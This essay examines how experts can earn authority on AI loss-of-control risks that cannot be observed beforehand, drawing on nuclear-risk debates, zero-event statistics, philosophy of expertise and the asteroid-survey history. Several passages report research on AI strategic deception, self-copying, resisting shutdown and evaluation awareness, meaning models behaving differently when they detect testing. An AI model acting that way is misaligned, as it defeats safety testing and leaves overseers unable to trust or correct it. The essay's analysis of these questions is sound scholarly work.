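# Expert authority on AI risks that cannot be observed before they happen

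## What does it mean for a risk to be unverifiable in advance?

A risk is unverifiable in advance if nobody can establish by observation, before the harm happens, whether it will happen or how likely it is. Loss of control over an AI system that nobody has built is a risk of this kind, unlike most drug side effects.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller and its possible effects on the liver. The researchers planned to count liver problems in 1,250 patients who took the drug and in a similar number who did not. They wanted the comparison because they expected about 16 cases among the 1,250 even if the drug did no harm. That estimate rests on a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. If the drug harms livers at all often, the count will show it.

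Loss of control over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, stated in February 2026 that the systems of that time posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that such scenarios would take substantially greater capabilities. So there are no cases to count. An expert who warns of loss of control has arguments and indirect evidence, which means observations of a smaller case, a component, a model or a precursor rather than of the feared event itself.

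Whether the risk of losing control of AI can be verified in advance depends on how loss of control is defined, and definitions vary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects several, some about AI systems that actively undermine human control and others about human oversight that fails. It adds that people could lose control through sheer disruption, without any AI system gaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) starts from a broad definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Anyone can look for that in existing systems. The problem of verification arises under the strict definition, which requires that people cannot get control back.

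When listeners cannot check a claim, they depend a good deal on the person who makes it. Experts have authority when people accept their claims because of who they are, without checking the claims themselves. Experts deserve that authority if they are reliable, but people may ignore a reliable expert, and a ministry may trust an unreliable one for years.

### Weinberg's trans-scientific questions

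The problem is older than AI. In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. He was thinking mostly of radiation and reactors.

His opening case concerns mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose to the public of about 150 millirem, roughly a two-hundredth as much. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem should raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice, because so small an increase is hard to distinguish from chance variation in the mutations that occur anyway. Even at 60% confidence, it would take 195 million. Raising the dose about thirtyfold, to what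 a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, reduces the number to about 10 million, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from mice to people.

Biologists did have indirect evidence. Experiments that compared X-rays with more strongly ionising radiation suggested that at low doses the effect grows with the square of the dose, not in proportion to it. A linear and a quadratic curve that agree at 30 roentgens differ by a factor of 200 at 150 millirem, where the linear curve gives a rise of half a per cent and the quadratic curve gives 0.0025 per cent. Weinberg called these experiments suggestive but not definitive, because they still relied on extrapolating from observed conditions to conditions nobody has observed.

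Engineers put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. They calculated this by drawing trees of possible accidents, in which each branch begins with the failure of a component, and filling in failure rates from tests of those components. Weinberg distrusted the result, partly because the number was so small and partly because nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor could fail. Measuring the rate directly was impractical because it would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors, running them for 10,000 years and counting the accidents.

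Experts could still settle parts of the reactor question. They all agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless the designers had added further countermeasures. Everyone who had studied whether all the rods could fail together thought the chance extremely small, but experts with equally sound credentials disagreed on whether to call the event incredible. Arguments about AI are often similar, with wide agreement on what a sufficiently capable and hostile system could do but no agreement on whether anyone will ever face one.

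Size creates a further difficulty. Engineers who design a jet engine build a full-scale prototype and use it to find and fix faults. A dam like Aswan, a large bridge or a 1,000-megawatt breeder reactor is too large for a full-scale prototype, so its design always relies on extrapolation. The first one built at full scale is the one put into service. Since it may be in use for a hundred years, it makes little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting the next one.

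Weinberg stretched his term to cover the behaviour of particular individuals (Kennedy guessing what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban crisis) and even judgements about which branches of science deserve money. A letter in reply in the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair, since Weinberg himself granted that enough time and money could in principle settle the questions about mice and reactors.

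He also thought that trans-scientific questions change what a listener should look for in an expert, which is one reason he favoured adversary hearings for them. In science proper, he wrote, the issue is competence, the ability to recognise scientific truth. In trans-science, credibility matters at least as much. By this he meant honesty, or whether witnesses tell the whole truth as they see it, including where science can no longer answer the question. Deserved authority includes both competence and credibility, but an expert who has both may still fail to persuade anyone.

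### What a clean record can show

Suppose that nothing has gone wrong so far. How much does that prove? Statistics has an exact answer, provided that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure, p, is the same in each. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

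(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate of an adverse event were above about 3/n, the chance of seeing none in n cases would be less than one in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. In the methoxyflurane study, zero liver problems among 1,250 patients would have put the upper limit on the rate at 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000.

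The result is an upper limit on how frequent an event could be, and people misread it as showing either more risk or less risk than it does. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more frequent than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the opposite worry, that readers will take zero detected events to mean that none occurred. A reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients, and for how long.

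Under the rule, bringing the ceiling for Weinberg's reactor down to one in ten million means that 3/n must equal 1/10,000,000, so n is 30 million reactor-years without a catastrophe. His imaginary programme of 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years supplies only a third of that, and 500 reactors would need 60,000 years. A reactor design whose true rate was exactly one in ten million would suffer three catastrophes on average in 30 million reactor-years, and would have only a one in twenty chance of suffering none. To have a good chance of passing the test, a design would have to be much safer than the standard.

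The method is of some use for less extreme accidents. Weinberg's later chapter *Science and Its Limits* discusses core melts, which an American study led by Norman Rasmussen had estimated in 1975 at one per 20,000 reactor-years. The core at Three Mile Island melted after about 700 reactor-years of experience with reactors of that general type. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt that early was about one in thirty. Weinberg noted that much of the discrepancy arose because the reactor differed from those Rasmussen had analysed. Another 1,500 reactor-years had since passed without a melt, enough for 78% confidence that the rate was below one per 1,000 reactor-years. He calculated that if 500 reactors ran until 2000 without a melt, one could claim with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one per 3,000 reactor-years, which is still almost seven times Rasmussen's estimate.

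Some statisticians dislike this approach. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* deals with events that are conceivable but have not yet occurred in the data, and it argues that a cautious-looking 95% bound can backfire when somebody uses it in a later decision. It recommends openly starting from a prior, a probability that reflects everything known before the trials, and updating it as results come in. This is good advice for a drug whose chemical relatives doctors have prescribed for decades. It helps much less with loss of control, where the prior itself is in dispute. An expert can supply one, but it will be a subjective probability, which states a degree of belief and is not calculated from observed frequencies.

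### Four reasons, and which of them apply to AI

A risk can be unverifiable in advance because the event is too rare, because the test would itself be the disaster, because the event has never happened, or because what would cause it does not exist. These problems often occur together, but solving one may not solve the others.

Weinberg's reactor risk is hard to verify because accidents are rare. The reactors exist and every year without an accident counts as a trial, but there are too few years. It is not clear that AI has this problem, since the people who worry most about loss of control do not think of it as a one-in-ten-million event. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous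 behaviour in time. If the true chance were one in ten, a hundred trials would easily reveal it, but nobody can run those trials.

Researchers cannot verify some AI risks in advance because a full test would risk causing the disaster itself. To learn whether a system would escape human control if it could, they would have to give it a real opportunity, and if it escaped in the strict sense, they could not end the experiment. They therefore use artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself to other machines. They rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the findings would hold in real use. No study earned the top rating for real use, and they suggest that no responsible experiment may ever earn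 it for the most dangerous properties. Their overall verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" is a rating of the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, a problem Weinberg's engineers never faced with jet engines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. One of its examples is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The report also counts such behaviour as an early warning of loss of control. Observing it is therefore both indirect evidence of danger and a reason to trust reassuring test results less.

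An event that has never happened poses a different problem from one that is rare. Core melts are rare, but after Three Mile Island there was at least one to count when estimating their frequency. Loss of control over AI, in the strict sense, has never happened, so it has no base rate. When an event has not occurred in n trials, the 3/n rule gives an approximate upper bound on its probability, at 95% confidence, but that bound depends on what counts as a trial. A million uneventful conversations with AI systems would cap the risk at three in a million per conversation, while thirty uneventful releases of new models would cap it at about one in ten per release. Both figures could describe the same period, and statistics alone can't determine which unit is right.

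Settling the unit would not be enough either, because the system that people fear does not exist yet. The rule assumes the same p in every trial, but the concern is that p will change as systems become more capable. Bengio and colleagues list what loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. They judged that the systems of early 2026 could not operate on their own for long enough, and that the evidence was insufficient to say whether existing capabilities and propensities would scale up to loss of control. Uuk and colleagues, whose evidence covers systems up to mid-2025, similarly say that their verdict puts no limit on the risk from more capable systems. Those systems may also have quite different designs, whereas engineers who extrapolate the risks of a large dam can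 work from its drawings.

Three of the four reasons therefore apply to loss of control, and the fourth, rarity, may also apply. These reasons do not apply to everything people fear from AI. Criminals already use AI systems for fraud and blackmail, so the victims can be counted. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited, a problem that better records would ease.

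## Why would unverifiability weaken an expert's authority?

People who cannot check a claim can still try to assess the person who makes it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how well a layperson can do this. He considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own on their subject, or none that he trusts. An official who hears one AI researcher warn of loss of control and another dismiss the idea is in much the same position.

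Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is blind. Goldman thought this too gloomy. The novice may not know an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but he can have reasons of his own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
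2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Alvin Goldman thought that track records might be the best of his five sources of evidence for deciding which experts to trust. They also seem the hardest to use, because a novice would apparently have to know astronomy to tell which of an astronomer's past answers were right.

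Goldman's solution is that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. People in 2000 who knew no astronomy could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe on that day will know. Goldman calls the statement "esoteric" for the first group and "exoteric" for the second. If someone keeps making esoteric statements that prove true once they become exoteric, a novice can infer that this person knows something the novice does not. The inference is stronger when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, than when the answer is yes or no and a coin toss would be right half the time.

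People can trust astronomers' prediction of an eclipse in 2130 without waiting to see it, because astronomers have correctly predicted so many others. Loss of control over AI, in the strict sense, has never happened, so experts' predictions of it can't be judged by earlier cases. Laypeople could confirm the claim only once it came true, when knowing whom to believe would no longer help.

### What the five sources are worth without the event

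Goldman points out that a novice may understand a statement and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Officials are in this position with many of the arguments about AI. They need no training to understand the claim that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would resist being switched off, but they may be unable to judge it. Goldman therefore looks for indirect signs of expertise. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and he never rebuts hers, the novice may infer that she knows more, even though he cannot judge the rebuttals. Quickness and polish are much weaker signs, because well-coached witnesses have them too. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* argues that criteria like Goldman's are useful but cannot rescue the novice from scepticism, since using them in the way he needs would itself take expertise. In an ordinary dispute, at least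 one of the experts may be in a position to know the answer. The central question about loss of control may instead be trans-scientific, in which case winning the debate shows only who has the better command of the indirect evidence.

What about the number of experts on each side? Goldman shows with a little probability theory why numbers alone can mislead. Let H be the disputed claim. The weight of one expert's belief in H is the ratio

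P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this by

P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is false).

Suppose each expert would accept a true claim eight times in ten and a false one four times in ten. One expert's belief then doubles the odds that the claim is true. If ten experts reached that belief independently, they would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. But if the other nine simply follow the first, they are as likely to agree with a false belief as with a true one, so their agreement adds no evidence and the ten together only double the odds. Followers who copy the first expert only some of the time also add nothing, unless they are more likely to copy true beliefs than false ones.

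According to Goldman, experts can be partly independent by making separate observations or experiments, or by critically examining each other's reasons for flaws the other missed. Nobody can observe an event that has not happened, so agreement about loss of control has to come mostly from criticism and from separate studies of indirect evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 77% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI should be taken seriously. This agreement is some evidence, but it would be more useful if we knew how many of the 77% had worked through the arguments and how many had picked up the prevailing view from colleagues. The claim is also mild, since many people would take a one-in-a-thousand risk seriously if the harm were large enough.

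When data are scarce, disagreement among experts is also less of a reason to doubt them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986) quotes a letter that Philip Handler, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sent with a 1980 report on low doses of radiation. Handler wrote that the sparser and less reliable the data, the more opportunity scientists have to disagree. He had let the report run late so that it could set out all the valid opinions and not suggest a consensus that did not exist. An official who waits for AI experts to agree before listening to any of them may therefore be waiting for a consensus that the evidence cannot yet support.

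Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Established experts certify a trainee once they judge that he has mastered their methods and what they regard as the basic facts, so a degree is worth about as much as the certifiers' expertise. Most degrees in AI certify that someone can build or study AI systems. In the same survey, 63% of the experts did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. 58% were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The survey's conclusion that expertise in AI development does not necessarily bring expertise in AI safety seems right.

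It also suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from real disagreement, because people who knew the concepts tended to be more concerned. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. A degree in AI safety would not settle the disagreement either. It would show that the holder had the approval of earlier safety researchers, whose own views on loss of control have never been tested.

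A novice can often find evidence of an expert's bias more easily than evidence of the expert's knowledge. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The direction of financial bias is clear in that case but harder to identify with AI. An employee of an AI company who warns that its products could escape human control may be advertising how powerful they are, and one who says they are harmless may be protecting sales. A safety researcher's grants may depend on there being a danger. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, such as when a research community habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders to attract funding, because the novice cannot correct for them by asking another member of the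 field. In many fields such overstatement comes to light when predictions fail, but this cannot happen if nobody can test the field's main prediction.

Unverifiability most weakens track records, which are potentially the best evidence of expertise. Suppose one expert puts the chance of losing control of AI by a certain date at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the date passes safely, the result favours the second expert by a ratio of only 1.1, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. If control is lost, the result favours the first by ten to one, but it comes too late to be of use. When a weather forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on a thousand different days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting the wet days, whereas the AI expert's forecast gets only one trial.

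AI researchers do have track records on other questions, such as what systems will be able to do and how soon. Laypeople can check those predictions within a few years, and a researcher who has often been right about them plainly knows something about AI. But that success may not carry over to predictions about loss of control.

All this applies equally to experts who offer reassurance. A researcher who says loss of control will never happen has no better record on the question than one who says it will, and their prediction is no easier to check.

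### Regularity and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were good. They reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly had not. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

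A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and a fire commander sees many fires. Long-term political forecasters have neither advantage. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of such forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task rather than the specialists, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

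Experts can also be good at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated" expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. AI researchers' expertise is probably fractionated too. Someone who trains models soon finds out whether a change has improved them, but gets no such feedback on whether people will keep control of much more capable ones.

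Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if models behave well because they recognise a test, a safety tester may learn the wrong lesson from experience.

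These conditions apply to intuition. An expert who argues step by step from stated premises does not depend on them in the same way, because other people can inspect the steps. But much of what governments hear about AI risk comes as a subjective probability, such as 10%. To the extent that the figure rests on intuition, it is fair to ask what experience trained that intuition. The expert's confidence is not much help in judging the figure. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often reflects the consistency of the available information rather than its quality, so flimsy but consistent evidence can produce great confidence.

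### Experts who share tests of validity

In *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) studied how governments come to rely on groups of experts that he calls epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in a particular domain. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, criteria of their own for weighing and validating knowledge in the field, and a set of practices directed at the problem.

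By this definition, AI researchers as a whole are a profession and not an epistemic community, much as Haas says of economists. A subgroup that shares a diagnosis and a policy aim, as Keynesians do in his example, might qualify. Researchers who work on loss of control look like a candidate, but it is unclear how far they share tests of validity. They would need to agree, for instance, on which experimental results should make everyone more or less worried.

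Haas regards claims to knowledge, backed by such tests, as the main source of an epistemic community's power. But he adds in a footnote that outsiders may accept that the tests exist, and that it is less clear whether they could identify or evaluate them. A ministry may therefore defer to a community because its members visibly have standards, without knowing whether those standards are good. Haas acknowledges that he is studying the influence of such communities, not the correctness of their advice, so in the terms used here he explains actual authority but not deserved authority.

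He does offer one way to tell an epistemic community from an interest group. When anomalies undermine its members' beliefs about causes, an epistemic community withdraws from the policy debate, whereas an interest group carries on. This is a good test where anomalies can appear, but if a theory mainly concerns systems that nobody has built, few observations will clearly contradict it. An outsider may then wait a long time to learn which kind of group is speaking.

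### The argument for a permanent limit

These difficulties suggest that experts on the gravest AI risks face more than a temporary shortage of evidence. The argument can take the form of four premises:

1. Nobody can observe the gravest AI risks before they occur.
2. Authority on a claim depends on outsiders being able to check the expert on claims of that kind.
3. Evidence from existing systems cannot replace that check.
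4. Each new generation of systems renews the gap.

If the first three premises are true, experts who warn of loss of control currently lack authority on it. If the fourth is also true, they can never gain it, because what researchers learn about one generation of systems leaves them just as ignorant of the next. The first premise holds for loss of control in the strict sense. The third and fourth depend on how far findings about one system apply to another. The second is a general claim about expertise that is open to doubt on ordinary grounds.

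Premise 2 is false as a description of how people behave. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) observes that people trust doctors, lawyers and auditors, often without understanding most of their reasons. One of the epistemic communities in the volume that Haas introduces helped to shape nuclear arms control, although no government could check its members against a past nuclear war between superpowers. The premise is also false as a claim about when experts deserve authority, since an expert may be reliable even if nobody can find out. It is more plausible as the claim that outsiders have no good reason to treat an expert as reliable on a kind of claim unless they can check experts on claims of that kind. That version matters to a government, which has to decide whom to believe and cannot see reliability directly.

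Mathematicians are a hard case even for this version of the argument. Most people accept a theorem if mathematicians say it is true, without checking it themselves. Many theorems are about all whole numbers, so no event could settle whether they are true. Outsiders can check some of what mathematicians say. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes effort, but anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying. Still, success with factors is a weak reason to trust proofs about infinite sets.

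The deference also seems to rest on how mathematicians check each other's work. They agree almost completely on what counts as a proof, any trained person can go through one line by line, and whoever finds an error in a famous proof gains by announcing it. Their agreement therefore passes Goldman's test of independence, because they are much more likely to go on accepting a proof if it is sound than if it is not. An outsider can see all this without following a single proof, and can also see that disputes end and that the losers usually concede.

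People drive across a new bridge that has never carried a full load of traffic because other bridges have stood, though few of them have looked into the record of the engineer who designed it. Goldman explains that trust can spread from a few verified experts to many unverified ones, because it is reasonable to infer that people whom proven experts train or vouch for have comparable expertise. Kahneman and Klein add that engineers work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and that they typically decline to judge matters outside their competence. But this trust is weaker for a design whose faults may be of a new kind than for another bridge of a familiar type.

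*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) runs into those limits when it applies engineering methods to AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper examines one about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. In that case, AI might make possible attacks of a kind nobody has seen, and the argument relies on detecting and responding to them. The method then requires an assessment of the remaining risk, and the paper questions whether anyone can assess it adequately when the mechanisms are unknown in advance. Its own probabilities came from a Delphi process, a procedure for pooling expert judgements, in which language models played the experts. The paper expects human experts to do this work for the time being. In both cases the probabilities are based on judgement, whereas a bridge engineer can use load tests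 and past failures.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Outsiders need some connection between an expert's claim and a check they can see works, but that check need not involve outcomes of the kind the claim is about. For engineers the check is the record of similar structures, and for mathematicians it is a procedure that settles disputes among people with strong incentives to find mistakes. An expert with neither is asking for trust based on arguments, credentials and apparent honesty, which Goldman's novice can use only with difficulty.

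Both the experts who warn of loss of control and those who dismiss the warning are close to that position today. They have no history of similar cases and no procedure that reliably brings the two sides to agree. But under the weaker premise, unlike the original one, they could gain authority without a catastrophe if they developed tests that both sides accepted beforehand, and if outsiders could watch those tests succeed on related questions. Whether such tests are possible for AI, and whether they would still work for a new generation of systems, depends on premises 3 and 4.

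## How did asteroid researchers gain authority without an impact?

Nobody in recorded history has seen an asteroid a kilometre or more across hit the Earth. Yet governments pay astronomers to look for such asteroids and listen to them about whether one is coming. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman (1998), describes how the danger went from a scientific curiosity to a subject of congressional hearings. Chapman took part in many of the events and thought the search deserved more money, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about his own side's mistakes.

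### Craters, dinosaurs and a near miss

In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's. By 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard had written about the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth. Ralph Baldwin in 1949 and Ernst Öpik in 1957 also recognised that such an impact would be enormous and very rare, but hardly anyone took notice of any of them.

Scientists used the Moon to work out how rare large impacts are. It has no weather to wear its craters away, so its surface preserves a record of impacts over billions of years. To turn a count of the craters on a lunar plain into a rate, scientists needed to know the plain's age. They got ages from the rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back, which laboratories dated by the decay of radioactive elements in them. If a plain is three billion years old and has 30 large craters, then one formed there every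 hundred million years on average. The Earth moves through the same part of space, so scientists could then work out how often asteroids and comets hit it by allowing for its greater size and gravity.

The geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others showed that impacts had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona and several similar craters, which ended a long dispute about whether they were volcanic. Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin also used telescopes to search for asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and their counts provided a second way to estimate the danger.

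In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs and many other species. At Gubbio in Italy they had found a thin layer of rock, 65 million years old, with far more iridium than is normal in the Earth's crust. They attributed the iridium to an asteroid about six miles wide. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, thought their most revolutionary insight was that an object with only about a billionth of the Earth's mass could do so much damage to life. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater at Chicxulub in Mexico as the impact site. Most scientists outside palaeontology came to accept the theory, though some palaeontologists continued to reject it.

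In July 1981, NASA brought astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts to Snowmass, Colorado, to discuss whether impacts threatened civilisation today. Shoemaker chaired the meeting. The group estimated the hazard in terms that people could compare with floods or earthquakes, and drafted a 90-page report that NASA never published. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report, though some suspected that NASA had suppressed it because it discussed using nuclear explosives in space. The findings reached the public eight years after the meeting, in the last chapter of a popular book that Chapman wrote with the NASA scientist David Morrison.

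Even scientists who accepted that an impact had killed the dinosaurs were slow to take up the danger of an impact today. In 1988, Chapman and Morrison submitted a paper on that danger to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the past, but allowed a poster after an appeal.

In 1989 a small asteroid passed the Earth, and NASA exaggerated how close it had come to hitting, claiming in a press release that it would have collided if it had arrived six hours earlier. The two orbits do not quite cross, so a change of timing alone could not have caused a collision. The story made headlines around the world. That June, Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members, and the professional society of American aerospace engineers began to lobby for a better search. In September 1990 a House committee directed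 NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids much faster and how to deflect or destroy one.

According to Chapman, the statistical estimate of the danger was robust by that time and differed little from estimates made decades earlier. The researchers therefore deserved authority on the frequency of large impacts well before they had any in Congress. The change in 1989 was in publicity, some of which was inaccurate.

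### Spaceguard and the giggle factor

Morrison chaired the first of the two studies. His committee's 1992 report proposed a "Spaceguard Survey", named after a project in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than a kilometre within 25 years. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or roughly $300 million over the whole survey.

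The second study did considerable harm to the first. Its members met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The most prominent, Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, were advocates of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down missiles from space. Wood had argued that very small asteroids, which hit the Earth often, were a great danger. The astronomers present explained that these burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere, but many speakers had based their talks on Wood's analysis and proposed using anti-missile technology against them. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report.

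Journalists became more suspicious because the organisers had kept them out. Newspapers and talk radio asked whether former Cold Warriors were looking for a new enemy, and whether astronomers just wanted new telescopes. Researchers also faced what they called the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh at anyone who warned of an asteroid impact. Carl Sagan, already known for his work on nuclear winter, took the danger seriously but worried about deflection, because a country that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

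NASA did little with either report. Wesley Huntress, who ran its solar system exploration, saw work on the hazard as competing with the basic research he favoured. The agency sent Congress brief, watered-down versions in 1993, printed very few copies and issued no press release. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 was left by the time it awarded the money.

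The psychologist Paul Slovic polled the public at about this time and found that only a quarter had heard of the hazard. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about the danger but wary of plans to counter it, especially military ones. So the public gave the experts some authority on the facts and much less on the response, which was reasonable given what had happened at Los Alamos.

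In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision and watched it from all over the world. It left dark marks as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragments had hit, Congress asked NASA for a survey plan. A committee led by Eugene Shoemaker found that newer electronic detectors would make the survey much cheaper, at about $60 million over 15 years. NASA sent the plan to Congress in 1995 but recommended against starting the survey, for lack of money.

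In 1998 NASA gave way and adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. That May, members of both parties criticised it at a House hearing for having neglected the subject. In 2005 Congress added the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres.

The comet that struck Jupiter helped the astronomers' case, but it does not fully explain their success, because NASA turned down a survey the following year. NASA's eventual commitment was small, about $3 million a year according to Morrison, and by then it had become conventional wisdom that such a cheap search was worth doing. Funding at that level does not show that the government would spend billions because the same experts advised it.

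### How a survey makes the risk checkable

Chapman puts the base rate at one impact every 100,000 years by an object more than a kilometre across, or a chance of about one in 1,000 per century. Human history is too short to establish that rate. Suppose that reliable records go back 5,000 years, or 50 centuries, and contain no such impact. Under the 3/n rule, they show only that the chance is unlikely to be above 3/50, or 6% per century. The estimate based on craters is 60 times lower than that limit.

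A base rate is still an average, and Morrison warned that averages mean little to most people for this hazard. By his estimate, each person has very roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying from an impact in any given year, but in almost every year nobody does, and then in one year a billion people might. It is more useful to know when and where the next large impact will happen, which the survey is meant to determine by finding the asteroids one at a time and calculating where each is going.

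A telescope photographs the same piece of sky several times, and software picks out the points of light that have moved against the stars. One night's images can be enough to calculate a preliminary orbit. Observations over the following weeks and years make the orbit more precise, and astronomers can then use the laws of motion to predict the asteroid's position for about a century ahead. Predictions beyond one or two centuries are often unreliable, because each close pass by the Earth magnifies small errors. An asteroid that is going to hit the Earth will usually fly past it many times first, so a survey has a good chance of finding it decades in advance.

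Outsiders can check these orbits themselves. Each orbit gives the asteroid's future positions in the sky, and anyone with a good enough telescope can look. Amateur astronomers do much of this follow-up work. The predictions rest on the same mechanics as the eclipse forecasts in Goldman's example. Astronomers have also correctly predicted a few impacts. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency's centre for near-Earth objects, reports that in 2024 astronomers discovered four small asteroids before they hit the Earth and tracked them until impact.

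Although a large asteroid would do far more damage than a small one, its path is calculated in almost the same way, so the prediction that a particular large asteroid will miss the Earth for the next hundred years is very similar to predictions that have already come true thousands of times. Nobody can yet identify the AI systems they fear and predict what those systems will do in this way.

Morrison's committee estimated in 1992 that finding 90% of the large asteroids would account for about three quarters of all the dangerous objects. Most of the rest were comets arriving from the outer solar system for the first time, which are much harder to find in advance. The original risk was one in 1,000 per century, and three quarters of it came from objects that the survey would find. If astronomers found those objects and showed that none was on a collision course, the remaining risk would be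 a quarter of the original, or one in 4,000 per century.

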